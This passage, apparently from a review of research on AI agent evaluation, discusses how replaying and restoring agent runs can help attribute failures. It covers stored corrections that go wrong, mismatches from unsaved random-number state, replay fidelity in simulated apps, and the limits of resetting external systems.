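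A correction that was right once can also do harm later. Pu and colleagues built look-alike tasks in which the stored correction was wrong, such as a request for people strictly above 18. Memory made the outcome worse in 11.8 percent of cases, and in 34.2 percent when they removed the stored conditions. When they assigned records to decisions at random, the benefit disappeared. The medical cases had the same problem, because advice that was true of one patient could be wrong for the next.

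CounterMem avoids the causal uncertainty of those cases because its practice tasks hardly involve chance. A database returns the same answer to the same query, and a proof checker always accepts the same proof, so trying the alternative from a copied state gives the true counterfactual. But this test shows only the result of that one action, as judged by a checker that may miss errors, and not how a long run would have continued.

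### When a run cannot be restored

All of these methods assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each using a fixed rule instead of a language model. Restored copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final result of the task was the same throughout, so checking only for success would have missed the problem.

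Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several methods that change a step and run the agent again, including those of Shah and of Bonagiri and colleagues. None of the papers on these methods reported how often a restored run matched the original. Canale and Soulis's program does check for a match, by repeating every recorded action and requiring identical results before it changes anything.

Recorded runs are often hard to repeat exactly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each action raised this to 68. Most mismatches were in details such as the text of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and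 test results, 66 replays matched under the original settings. But a live agent reads the token text and might act differently because of it. In one case, two restored versions of a run passed every check and then stored different codes in response to the same password-reset request.

Shah notes that the output of a language model run on a company's servers can vary even at the setting that should always pick the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. Exact replay may then be impossible, in which case researchers can only compare success rates over many runs. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

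The firmest limit on replay is that the outside world can't always be reset. Luan and colleagues require that any external system be reset, restored or cut off from the replay. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and CounterMem works only where the program can copy or reset the state. A refund, a canceled order or an email can be undone in a simulated shop because the customer is part of the program. If an agent has sent a real customer the wrong email, an investigator can show what the agent would have written instead, but not how the customer would have replied. Predicting the reply requires a model of the customer, and that model's accuracy is as hard to check as the accuracy of a prediction about how a patient would have responded to a different drug.
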